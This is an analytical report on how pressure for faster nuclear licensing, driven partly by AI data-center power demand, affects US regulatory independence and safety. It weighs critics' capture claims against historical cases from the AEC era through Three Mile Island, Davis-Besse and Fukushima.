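Supporters of the orders can reply that data centers need power too soon for the country to wait for consensus. Fingleton was just as impatient, warning the prime minister that "you will be told you need time to consider, consult and dilute". Britain's delays give this reply some support. The NRC had proposed nearly all of its new rules within 16 months of EO 14300, while Britain was well behind its own schedule ten months after its review. But writing rules quickly is not the same as licensing reactors quickly, and the NRC shortened its review of Hermes 2 before any of the new rules existed.

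Developers are divided too. One roundtable participant thought that TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos were happy with the NRC, and that start-ups not working with the agency were behind the orders. Longstreth and colleagues see a particular danger in start-ups, because a company facing bankruptcy has reason to take bigger risks to get a demonstration reactor running. They think the NRC has to be more careful as a result.

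Critics worry that support for efficiency gives cover to deregulation. In July, Democrats warned that one of the House bills could sideline independent safety experts (Portuondo, 2026, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*). Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, said he would support the package only if the ACRS bill was amended (Finan, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*). That bill lets the ACRS decide whether an application raises anything new. This is a real safeguard, since the ACRS could still review a design that the NRC's leaders would prefer it to skip.

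The critics' worry is more convincing when applied to the six bills as a group. The bills would shorten hearings and reviews, raise pay and make DOE's decisions more open, but none of them would protect commissioners from dismissal or end White House review of the NRC's rules.

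## The case that AI demand is weakening nuclear safety rules

Some critics think the push to license reactors faster is dangerous, and that AI companies are a large part of the reason for it. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, both safety engineers, wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies. They think nuclear power could help replace fossil fuels, and fear that an accident caused by haste would permanently turn the public against it. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, make some of the same arguments but blame AI less.

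### A timetable that reactors cannot meet

AI companies have asked for between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, and a nuclear project often takes ten to twenty years. Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that nuclear power cannot meet this timetable, and that companies and officials have responded by trying to shorten the safety process. In a presentation they quote, Microsoft called licensing the "single biggest bottleneck" for new projects. Guerra and Khlaaf object that EO 14300's 18-month limit covers every design, including those with safety features nobody has evaluated. They also oppose using language models to draft licensing documents, partly because small errors could have serious consequences.

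The history supports only part of this account. Congress ordered a new licensing route for advanced reactors in 2019, and scientists were disputing the linear no-threshold model long before data centers needed reactors. AI demand helps explain why the push for reform became so urgent in 2025, but it explains less about what the reformers asked for, since they already wanted much of it.

The Trump administration has also tied AI to national security. One of the other orders that Trump signed in May 2025 directs DOE to designate AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities. Another cites "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and calls for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. According to ProPublica, Seth Cohen, DOE's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told an audience at the American Nuclear Society that losing "the AI war" would be like the Nazis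 getting the bomb first.

Guerra and Khlaaf think this language changes how much risk officials will accept. Safety rules depend on a judgment about which risks are worth taking for which benefits. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis, argued that this judgment depends on public values as well as science. If officials count victory over China as the benefit, they can justify much more radiation exposure than if they count only the value of the electricity. The companies that want the electricity also help define the emergency. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that there is an AI arms race, but their argument doesn't depend on that. Even in a real race, somebody would have to show that a particular reactor would be ready in time to affect it.

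### Who takes the risk and who gets the power

Americans have accepted some risk from nuclear plants because those plants supply homes and businesses with low-carbon electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that a reactor reserved for a data center breaks this bargain, because its neighbors bear the risk while a private company gets the electricity.

The law on accidents may make the bargain worse. *Nuclear-Powered AI*, an article on the law and policy website Just Security, considers a small reactor that a contractor runs under DOE authority on land leased to an AI company. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, the federal government would cover the contractor's liability. The AI company would fall outside the federal scheme, so victims might have to sue it in state court to establish what it owed them.

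The claim that the public gets nothing in return is too strong. Many planned reactors would feed the grid, and a data center that runs on nuclear power doesn't need the gas plant that might otherwise supply it. Supporters of faster licensing cite estimates that gas is far deadlier than nuclear power. Just Security also concedes that the climate benefit is real and that some environmental reviews should be faster. The claim is most persuasive for a reactor that serves a single private customer and gets a lighter review than a public plant would.

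Supporters of small reactors reply that these plants would release less radiation in an accident. Guerra and Khlaaf answer that companies plan to put several on one site, where a single event could disable them all, as happened to several units at Fukushima when they lost power. They also expect it to be hard for small reactors to match the economies of scale of large ones, which would give developers a reason to spend less on safety equipment. Researchers at the DOE's Oak Ridge National Laboratory have already proposed reducing or dropping features such as reinforced concrete containment.

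### Whether the regulator was slow

In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast interview *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*, Macfarlane disputes the claim that the NRC was the obstacle. She blames slow reviews on poor applications and says that companies trying to avoid the NRC want "a free pass". The Navy got its latest aircraft carrier reactor through an NRC review in 18 months because it submitted good work and answered questions quickly. The start-up Oklo often failed to answer the NRC's questions, and the agency rejected its application in 2022.

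The Navy has decades of experience with reactors, so its example is weak evidence of how fast a start-up could go, but it does show that 18 months can be enough for a good application. That weakens the objection to the deadline. Macfarlane also says that the executive orders assume the NRC should grant every application, but EO 14300 requires a decision within 18 months, not an approval. She is more convincing when she points out that the same orders told the agency to cut staff.

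Lyman calls the whole program "an experiment to test the tech bros' theory" that overregulation held nuclear power back. In an interview for *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), he predicts that the main obstacle may turn out to be something the NRC doesn't control. Safety advocates blame cheap gas and a lack of financing. If they are right, looser rules would add risk without adding many reactors. The research on construction costs gives them some support, since it found that regulation was one of several causes of those costs.

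### What reactor companies got from the government

ProPublica's March 2026 investigation contains the most detailed evidence of industry influence. While drafting the May 2025 orders, the White House gave leaders of several nuclear companies advance copies and a chance to suggest edits, according to documents ProPublica's reporters saw.

Cohen had joined the government through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team set up under Elon Musk. According to the investigation, he handed out hats from Valar Atomics, one of the companies that sued the NRC, while visiting the agency. The agency's ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules. Lawyers following the lawsuit had expected the courts to dismiss it, but Trump appointees pushed for a settlement.

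A DOE memo is stronger evidence than the hats because it connects a company's costs to a safety rule. The memo argued for changing radiation limits partly because Valar could save $1 million to $2 million on shielding for each reactor. DOE also rewrote its safety directives for test reactors and shared them with the companies before the public saw them. Lyman (2026) objected in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* that the new versions were vague and left too much to the companies' discretion.

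Some officials who oversee nuclear power have had ties to the industry. Energy Secretary Chris Wright used to sit on Oklo's board. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh was once vice president of regulatory affairs at Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors, according to *All the president’s yes-men?* (2026) from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear International. Nieh also spent 23 years on the NRC's staff, and a regulator needs people who know how plants work. These past roles might indicate the officials' sympathies, but they don't show how the officials make decisions.

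The government and some of the companies have replied. Oklo pointed out that Wright left its board when the Senate confirmed him. A DOE spokesperson told ProPublica that the department was committed to "the highest standards of safety" and that its radiation standards followed the best science. People familiar with Cohen's work had claimed that he reported to White House staff, which the White House denied. Valar and Cohen did not respond, and the NRC declined to comment. Nieh has since defended the NRC's plan to drop ALARA, arguing in POWER's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026) that clear dose thresholds would replace vague expectations without lowering safety standards. In these replies, no one disputed that companies were invited to edit the orders.

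### Who in AI owns a share of the reactors

The companies in ProPublica's account build reactors, so to show that AI companies are behind the pressure, critics also need to link the two industries. Investments are part of that link.

Amazon has the closest ties. It led a $500 million funding round for X-energy and has committed to buy up to 5 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2039 (The Next Web, *Amazon-backed nuclear startup X-Energy raises $1.02 billion in IPO*, 2026). In October 2026 X-energy announced plans for a second project, a 12-reactor plant in Indiana, and said that Amazon would provide development capital (X-energy, 2026). A month later the NRC cleared the company to build the four Long Mott reactors in Texas (Udinmwen, *Small nuclear reactors could soon power the next generation of AI*, 2026). Amazon therefore gains both as an investor and as a future customer when the NRC approves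 an X-energy reactor. But its purchase commitment runs to 2039, so Amazon is planning well beyond the 2028 deadline that Guerra and Khlaaf criticize.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been involved with two nuclear companies. He took Oklo public in May 2024 through a merger with an investment company he had founded, and chaired its board until 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo chair* explains that his departure made it easier for Oklo to explore a deal with OpenAI. Altman has also backed Helion, a fusion start-up, since 2015. He left its board in March 2026 as Helion and OpenAI began exploring a partnership, but kept a financial interest, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026).

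In May the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for records on whether he had used OpenAI to raise the value of companies he partly owns. Helion told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI. The committee did not suggest that he had influenced the NRC.

Other technology investors have had more visible access to the government. Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, has invested in a nuclear fuel start-up and a reactor company. ProPublica reports that in late 2024 Thiel questioned a candidate for a senior DOE nuclear job about deregulation. Valar's investors include Palmer Luckey, who founded the defense company Anduril, and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir.

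Guerra and Khlaaf worry that AI companies that have invested in their own power suppliers will push them to begin operating before they are ready. The suppliers include start-ups, many of which have never run a reactor and so may lack the experience to resist. This is a plausible risk, but the evidence so far consists of investments and incentives, and doesn't include a case in which an AI company got a reactor developer or the NRC to relax a safety requirement.

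### Testing the charge of capture

Critics of the NRC's new direction often call it regulatory capture. In Scientific American's *Killing a Nuclear Watchdog’s Independence Threatens Disaster*, three nuclear engineers apply the term to White House control itself. That usage blurs the distinction between capture and political control, which need different remedies.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture must first explain what policy would serve the public, specifically enough that evidence could prove the explanation wrong. They must then show that actual policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, they must show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

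There is good evidence that nuclear companies wanted looser safety rules. Valar's chief executive has called radiation limits a top barrier to the industry's growth, and nuclear companies had the chance to edit the orders. The evidence that the companies caused the shift is weaker, since Trump's advisers may have wanted the same changes anyway and think tanks had argued for some of them for years. Comparing the companies' suggested edits with the signed orders would show how much the companies changed.

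DOE has clearly moved policy toward the companies by dropping ALARA and rewriting its directives for test reactors. At the NRC, the most disputed changes are still proposals. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, Lyman says the proposed security rule is meant "to save reactor owners money". But saving owners money can also serve the public if the spending added little safety. To show capture, critics would need to show that the NRC has repeatedly chosen the cheaper rule against its own technical evidence, or approved applications as weak as the one Oklo submitted. The NRC's enforcement record does not yet show a retreat, since the agency took almost as many escalated actions in 2025 as in 2024.

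The evidence of political control is much stronger. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of DOE or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. Cohen sits on a steering committee that oversees changes at the NRC. If the agency and the White House disagree about a rule, the president decides. In a meeting at DOE's Idaho laboratory, Cohen told officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." Nieh rejects this account and told a House committee in April that the agency was not under attack (Portuondo 2026, *‘Not under attack’: NRC chair dismisses claims of Trump interference*).

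Political control has sometimes worked against the industry. The commissioners were ready in May 2025 to publish a rule giving fusion companies their own path to a license, but it was still under White House review the following February. That delay is hard to explain if the regulator simply served the industry. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who wanted looser standards and faster licensing, was reportedly furious when a White House official made clear that the energy secretary was in charge. She resigned in the summer of 2025, citing family reasons.

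An industry can still get what it wants through political control of its regulator. The companies that edited the executive orders did not need to persuade the NRC's engineers, because the White House could instruct the NRC. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* recommends restoring the agency's independence, which would make this route much harder. Companies could still lobby Congress or the NRC itself, but they would have to persuade people who could say no to the president.

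## What earlier accidents showed about pressure on regulators

The fear that a regulator under pressure will overlook a dangerous flaw comes mostly from history. Critics cite the AEC, Three Mile Island, a near-accident in Ohio in 2002 and the Fukushima disaster of 2011. In each case, someone wanted more reactors, or more electricity from existing ones, while the regulator or its advisers had reason to worry. But pressure did not always cause what went wrong, and no disaster followed when Congress threatened the NRC's budget in 1998.

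### The Atomic Energy Commission

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the AEC to both encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. Officials feared losing what Commissioner Thomas Murray called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. They also worried about regulating too heavily. Commissioner Willard Libby warned that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation" (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*).

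In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Fermi 1 would be a fast breeder reactor, which makes new fuel as it runs, and engineers knew much less about breeders than about water-cooled designs. The ACRS told the commissioners privately that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could settle the open questions on schedule.

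Much of the pressure for speed came from Congress. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, thought private industry was moving too slowly, and two of them proposed making the AEC build six pilot plants itself. At a budget hearing that June, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee suggested that the Detroit group did not intend to build its reactor. Although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, replied that the group would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend.

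The commissioners granted the permit on August 2 by three votes to one. The AEC's staff had been more optimistic than the ACRS because the company had agreed to run tests that might answer the committee's questions. Under the conditional permit, the company still had to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit in such circumstances, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". When the governor of Michigan asked for the ACRS report, the AEC refused.

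Members of the Joint Committee had been demanding faster progress, but they were angry that the AEC had not told them about the ACRS's doubts. In 1957 Congress wrote the ACRS into law, made its reports on applications public and required a hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to the Price-Anderson bill on accident insurance, which the agency and the industry both wanted. Nourbakhsh (2023) likewise traces the ACRS's legal status partly to the Fermi dispute. Many reformers now want to end the mandatory hearings and routine ACRS reviews, which began almost 70 years ago as a response to a permit granted despite expert doubts.

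After Fermi 1 reached full power in 1966, a problem with the flow of its sodium coolant melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, and Longstreth and colleagues reject the later claim that "we almost lost Detroit". The accident fits the ACRS's view that engineers knew too little about the design, but it does not show that the permit put the city in danger.

The next pressure came from the industry. Manufacturers sold 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. Construction permits took longer to get, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. Walker and Wellock give a smaller increase, from about a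 year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, probably because the two estimates use different methods.

Some of the delay was justified. In the six years between the order for the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey and its start-up in 1969, the AEC issued permits for 38 larger reactors. Operating experience at the time was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Larger reactors produce more heat after they shut down, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break through the containment building. Preventing a release of radioactive material now depended on emergency cooling, which pumps water into a reactor that has lost its normal cooling water. The AEC had done few tests of these systems, and it diverted money from that research to breeder reactors over the objections of the ACRS and its regulatory staff.

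In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho electrically heated a simulated core 9 inches long, drained its cooling water through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the emergency coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core. A real core was 12 feet long and differed in other ways, so the tests did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. But the results were alarming, and the AEC's methods had not predicted them. Utilities and the Joint Committee were pressing the agency to license plants faster, and opponents of several new reactors would have welcomed the results. The AEC withheld them, even from the Joint Committee, while it prepared a response.

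In June 1971 the AEC issued temporary cooling standards before its own task force had finished studying the problem, hoping to settle the matter quietly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then two years old, called the standards vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories also had doubts. The agency agreed to public hearings, which began in early 1972, took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the new rules led one plant to close and others to go through slow redesigns.

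In 1971 the AEC lacked the evidence to justify its engineers' trust in the emergency cooling equipment, and hiding the tests made its assurances less believable. The engineers may still have been right, since the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island began to work as designed before the operators cut it back. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency's haste supported critics' claims that it cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety.

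Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving safety to the NRC and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of DOE. Critics wanted the split because they distrusted a regulator that also promoted the industry. President Nixon wanted an agency that could focus on licensing plants and presumably do it faster, especially after the 1973 Arab oil embargo. The legal separation has lasted half a century, although DOE officials now help direct changes at the NRC.

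### Three Mile Island

By 1978 the NRC was again under pressure to license plants faster, and President Carter's administration had asked Congress for a law to shorten the process. But the accident that followed started with a fault at a plant already running.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not make this clear. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

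The NRC could have foreseen the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received a warning. The NRC also had information about such malfunctions, but no office that systematically collected and shared it.

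Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), found that the NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and neglected the safety of operating ones. It also found traces of the "old AEC promotional philosophy" in some offices. But the commission put much of the blame on complacency, because years without a serious accident had convinced people in the industry and the agency that the plants were safe enough. Pressure for licenses may have drawn attention away from operating plants, but the commission did not find that the NRC had ignored a known danger at Three Mile Island to keep the reactor running.

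The Kemeny commission also recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could remove, because it thought the existing structure left nobody clearly in charge. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more authority, especially in an emergency. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the view that the main lesson of the accident was to protect regulators from presidential control, because a single administrator would have been easier for the president to control as well as easier to hold responsible.

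The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980 and approved its first new reactor for full power that August. It tightened operator training, had companies examine their control rooms, and set up an office to study malfunctions across the country. It also placed resident inspectors at every plant, a practice the AEC had first tried at two sites in 1974. Total inspection hours doubled by the early 1980s, but the number of inspection procedures more than doubled, and inspectors struggled to finish them on time.

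Some of these reforms proved easier to keep than others. Resident inspectors are still at the plants, although the order of May 2025 directed the NRC to trim its inspection program. The emergency planning rule required companies to prepare for evacuations within ten miles of a plant, with help from state and local governments. New York soon refused to take part in plans for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, which never went into commercial operation. When Massachusetts also refused to take part in plans for the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, the NRC changed its rule in 1988 to let the company's own plan suffice. The NRC assumed that officials would help in a real emergency, and Seabrook got its license.

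The industry also created its own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, after the Kemeny commission urged companies to set and police higher standards than the NRC's. INPO sends teams of specialists, including staff from other companies, to examine how each plant is run. It grades the plants confidentially and tells their chief executives the results and how they compare with their peers. A poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs. Joseph Rees' *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, explains that competitors cooperated because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them.

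Peer pressure had limits. INPO, the private watchdog, warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years that the plant was poorly run, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and senior executives left. In this case INPO had much more influence once the government had shown that it would close a plant.

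American reactors became far more reliable in the following years. Their average capacity factor was just over 60 percent in the 1980s, when Germany's was 74 percent, but had begun to exceed 90 percent by 2000. The improvement was not due only to INPO and the NRC. *Book review*, an essay on a history of nuclear risk published on the forum LessWrong, points out that operators had gained experience and the technology had matured.

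### The budget threat of 1998

By the mid-1990s the NRC faced complaints that it was both too strict and too lenient, and both could be true because inspectors differed. An industry-commissioned 1994 study by the consulting firm Towers Perrin concluded that the NRC's official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Forty-one percent of the plant employees surveyed said the NRC had retaliated when they didn't do what it asked. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, cites NRC inspectors who told the agency's inspector general in 1993 that they could lose rewards and promotions for finding violations.

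Events at the Millstone plant in Connecticut pushed the NRC to be stricter. For years the plant had moved its entire core into the spent fuel pool during refueling, though the rules normally allowed only a third at a time. The NRC knew about the practice. After employees complained and appeared on the cover of *Time* in 1996, the agency ruled that Millstone's three reactors, all shut down by then, could restart only with a vote of its commissioners. The commissioners let two restart, in 1998 and 1999, and the owner permanently closed the third. The NRC's own task force judged that the refueling practice mattered little for safety. In 1997 the inspector general complained that the agency was now enforcing every rule strictly, which drew attention to minor problems.

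In June 1998 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who led the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, moved to cut the agency by about a third unless it changed its methods. Jackson (1998), in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, warned that the plan would remove more than 700 of the NRC's 2,934 staff, including over 500 who worked on reactor oversight, almost 40 percent of the staff in that area. Jackson thought many of the complaints behind the plan were old industry complaints.

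The Senate passed a far smaller cut. It gave the NRC $470.8 million, about 4 percent less than the agency had requested, and the House gave it slightly less. In a letter to Domenici that July, the NRC chairman estimated that the agency would lose about 170 jobs by the end of fiscal year 2000 under the Senate's figure. The agency was already cutting back its inspections, oversight and some safety research to satisfy Congress. It also sped up license renewals. The House wanted decisions within two years, and the NRC had planned on three. The NRC renewed the license of its first applicant, the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, in March 2000, less than two years after receiving the application.

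The larger result was a new inspection system. The NRC had been grading plants on broad areas of performance and putting the worst on a "watch list". Companies found the grades subjective. In July 1998 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed a replacement, as the NRC's historian, Wellock, shows in the presentation *Near Death*. The agency suspended the old system, tested a new one at eight reactors and introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000.

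Under this system, the NRC combines inspectors' findings with measurements such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. It gives each result a color, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red. The agency then uses a published chart to decide how to respond, instead of relying mainly on managers' impressions. Inspectors still have to find the problem and judge how serious it is, and companies can contest that judgment.

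David Lochbaum, who directed nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, was one of the NRC's best-known critics. San Onofre Safety's *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget* (2012) quotes him as saying that in June 1998 the NRC "even stopped pretending to be an aggressive regulator". The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* also accuses Jackson of going easier on the industry after Domenici's threat. Yet Lochbaum later praised the inspection system that resulted, as did the industry. The criticism and the praise are compatible, because clear, published ratings can improve on a manager's impressions even if an agency adopts them under threat and has fewer people to carry them out.

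The episode partly fits the definition of capture, because the industry asked for a change, Congress threatened the regulator and the regulator made the change. But capture also means that policy moved away from the public interest, and a leading critic's approval is evidence against that. The NRC had also endorsed wider use of risk estimates in 1995, three years before the threat. The system has lasted more than 25 years, though it failed its first serious test.

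### Davis-Besse

That test came at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would pour out of the reactor. In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31.

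FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor for refueling at the end of March 2002, because an extra shutdown would cost money. NRC staff doubted the company's evidence that the nozzles were sound, and in November they drafted an order to close the plant. Their managers did not issue the order and instead accepted a compromise under which FirstEnergy would shut down by February 16.

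In March 2002 workers repairing the nozzles found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that in the year before the shutdown the reactor had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. The agency's goal for a reactor is less than 1 in 10,000 a year.

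The NRC inspector general's December 2002 report, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, found that a major reason for the compromise was a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. NRC staff also seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law requires reasonable assurance of safety. NRC Chairman Richard Meserve rejected the finding about cost and defended the staff's decision as a reasonable technical judgment.

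Meserve had a point about what the staff knew. They were deciding about cracked nozzles, not a hole in the lid, and FirstEnergy had misled them about the lid's condition. A December inspection would also have found the hole only about six weeks earlier, after it had been growing for years. But the NRC had missed other chances to find it. In 2000 an agency inspector had access to a company report with a photograph of rust-colored deposits on the lid, and nobody at the NRC followed it up. The new inspection system gave little warning either, since the plant had been getting good ratings.

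Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest fine up to then, and the company paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. The agency required thorough inspections of reactor lids across the country, but in 2004 Congress's auditors found that it had no clear guidance on when to order a shutdown. In 2006 the NRC began checking for signs of a poor safety culture as part of its oversight system.

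This case is the best American evidence that pressure can weaken safety decisions even without a threat from a member of Congress. The regulator had a specific warning and its staff had written the order, but the order was delayed, and an official investigation linked the delay to the owner's costs.

### Fukushima

Japan's case is worse because the warnings went unheeded for years and disaster followed. Until 2012, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the two, and the utilities often knew more than their inspectors.

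On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami up to about 15 meters high then flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. The plant's main buildings stood 10 meters above the sea, and its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of less than 6 meters.

TEPCO and NISA had reason to expect worse. In 2002 a government panel warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the offshore trench. By 2006 both knew that a wave higher than the site could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the panel's warning to estimate a possible wave of 15.7 meters. Executives asked for further study and did not build new defenses. TEPCO reported the estimate to NISA on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

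Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people. *The Official Report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Regulators had let companies put off improvements and worked with them to avoid rules that might lead to lawsuits or shutdowns. In the early 1990s, when officials were considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, they asked utilities to help write the explanation of why plants didn't need to.

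These findings fit a strict definition of capture better than anything in the American cases. The industry wanted weaker requirements and helped to write them, and the requirements concerned the failure that destroyed the plant. Stricter requirements might not have prevented the accident, however. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the government was not liable to evacuees, because the tsunami was so much larger than predicted that a seawall designed for the predicted one would probably not have stopped it. The ruling did not settle whether cheaper measures, such as waterproofing the electrical rooms, might have saved the reactors.

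In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission outside the economy ministry. Its July 2013 rules required plants to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis and for a long loss of power. The rules applied to old reactors as well as new ones, so every plant had to pass a review before restarting.

Successive governments have wanted the reactors restarted, at first to replace imported fuel and later also to supply data centers and chip factories. The NRA has nevertheless blocked reactors several times. In 2020 the Sendai 1 reactor had to close for months because its owner had missed a deadline for building defenses against terrorism. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after serious security lapses, and it did not lift the ban until the end of 2023. In November 2024 it rejected the Tsuruga 2 reactor,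 which may stand above an active fault. This was the first rejection under the new rules. In January 2026 it suspended its review of the Hamaoka plant after the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have selected data that understated the earthquake risk.

The NRA has given way on other matters. After Fukushima, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. In 2023 the government wanted to exclude time reactors had spent shut down from the limit, which would let some run past the age of 60. The NRA approved matching safety rules by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against them, arguing that the change did nothing for safety, and a member who voted in favor complained of being rushed. The new law moved control of operating periods to the economy ministry, but the NRA kept the power to inspect aging reactors and refuse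 to let them continue.

By early 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors that existed before the disaster had restarted. The latest was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, TEPCO's first restart since 2011. Courts, local governments and the cost of upgrades caused some of the delay, so the low number does not measure the NRA's strictness. Its refusals are better evidence, because they show that the new regulator could still stop a large utility from running a reactor that the government wanted, fourteen years after a disaster blamed on collusion.

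### Does pressure make accidents more likely?

People remember these cases because something went wrong. A fair test would also count the times when regulators gave way and nothing happened, and the accidents that happened without pressure on regulators. The AEC approved dozens of large reactors in the rush of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and only one of them, Three Mile Island 2, has melted down. Many of the others still run, but they went through costly changes after 1979, so their record does not show that the original reviews were good enough.

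The 1998 threat to the NRC's budget is the clearest case of pressure without a disaster. Reactors became more reliable afterward, and a leading critic came to support the new inspection system. Davis-Besse came close to an accident less than four years later, but the hole in its reactor lid had probably begun to form before the new system started. No investigation has shown that the budget threat caused the NRC to miss the hole.

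Japan's Onagawa plant had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi. It was closer to the center of the 2011 earthquake and met a tsunami of similar height, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen to build it almost 15 meters above the sea. The weak regulator left safety to each company's judgment. That did not make disaster certain, but TEPCO, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, showed worse judgment than Tohoku Electric.

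Phillip Lipscy, Kenji Kushida and Trevor Incerti extended this comparison in *The Fukushima Disaster and Japan's Nuclear Plant Vulnerability in Comparative Perspective* (2013), which compared the heights of coastal nuclear plants, their seawalls and their backup generators with the largest waves recorded nearby. Japan was poorly prepared by international standards, and within Japan the older plants and those of the largest utilities were especially exposed. This pattern may reflect powerful companies' greater ability to resist costly demands, but large utilities also built many of the earliest plants, when engineers knew less about tsunamis.

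Meltdowns are too rare for most statistical work, so researchers study violations, inspections and minor failures instead. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), Jonathan Feinstein examined more than 1,000 NRC inspections from the years around Three Mile Island. He found that inspectors varied widely in how many violations they detected. A low count may therefore mean that a plant is safe or that its inspector misses violations, which makes it hard to judge a regulator by its enforcement figures.

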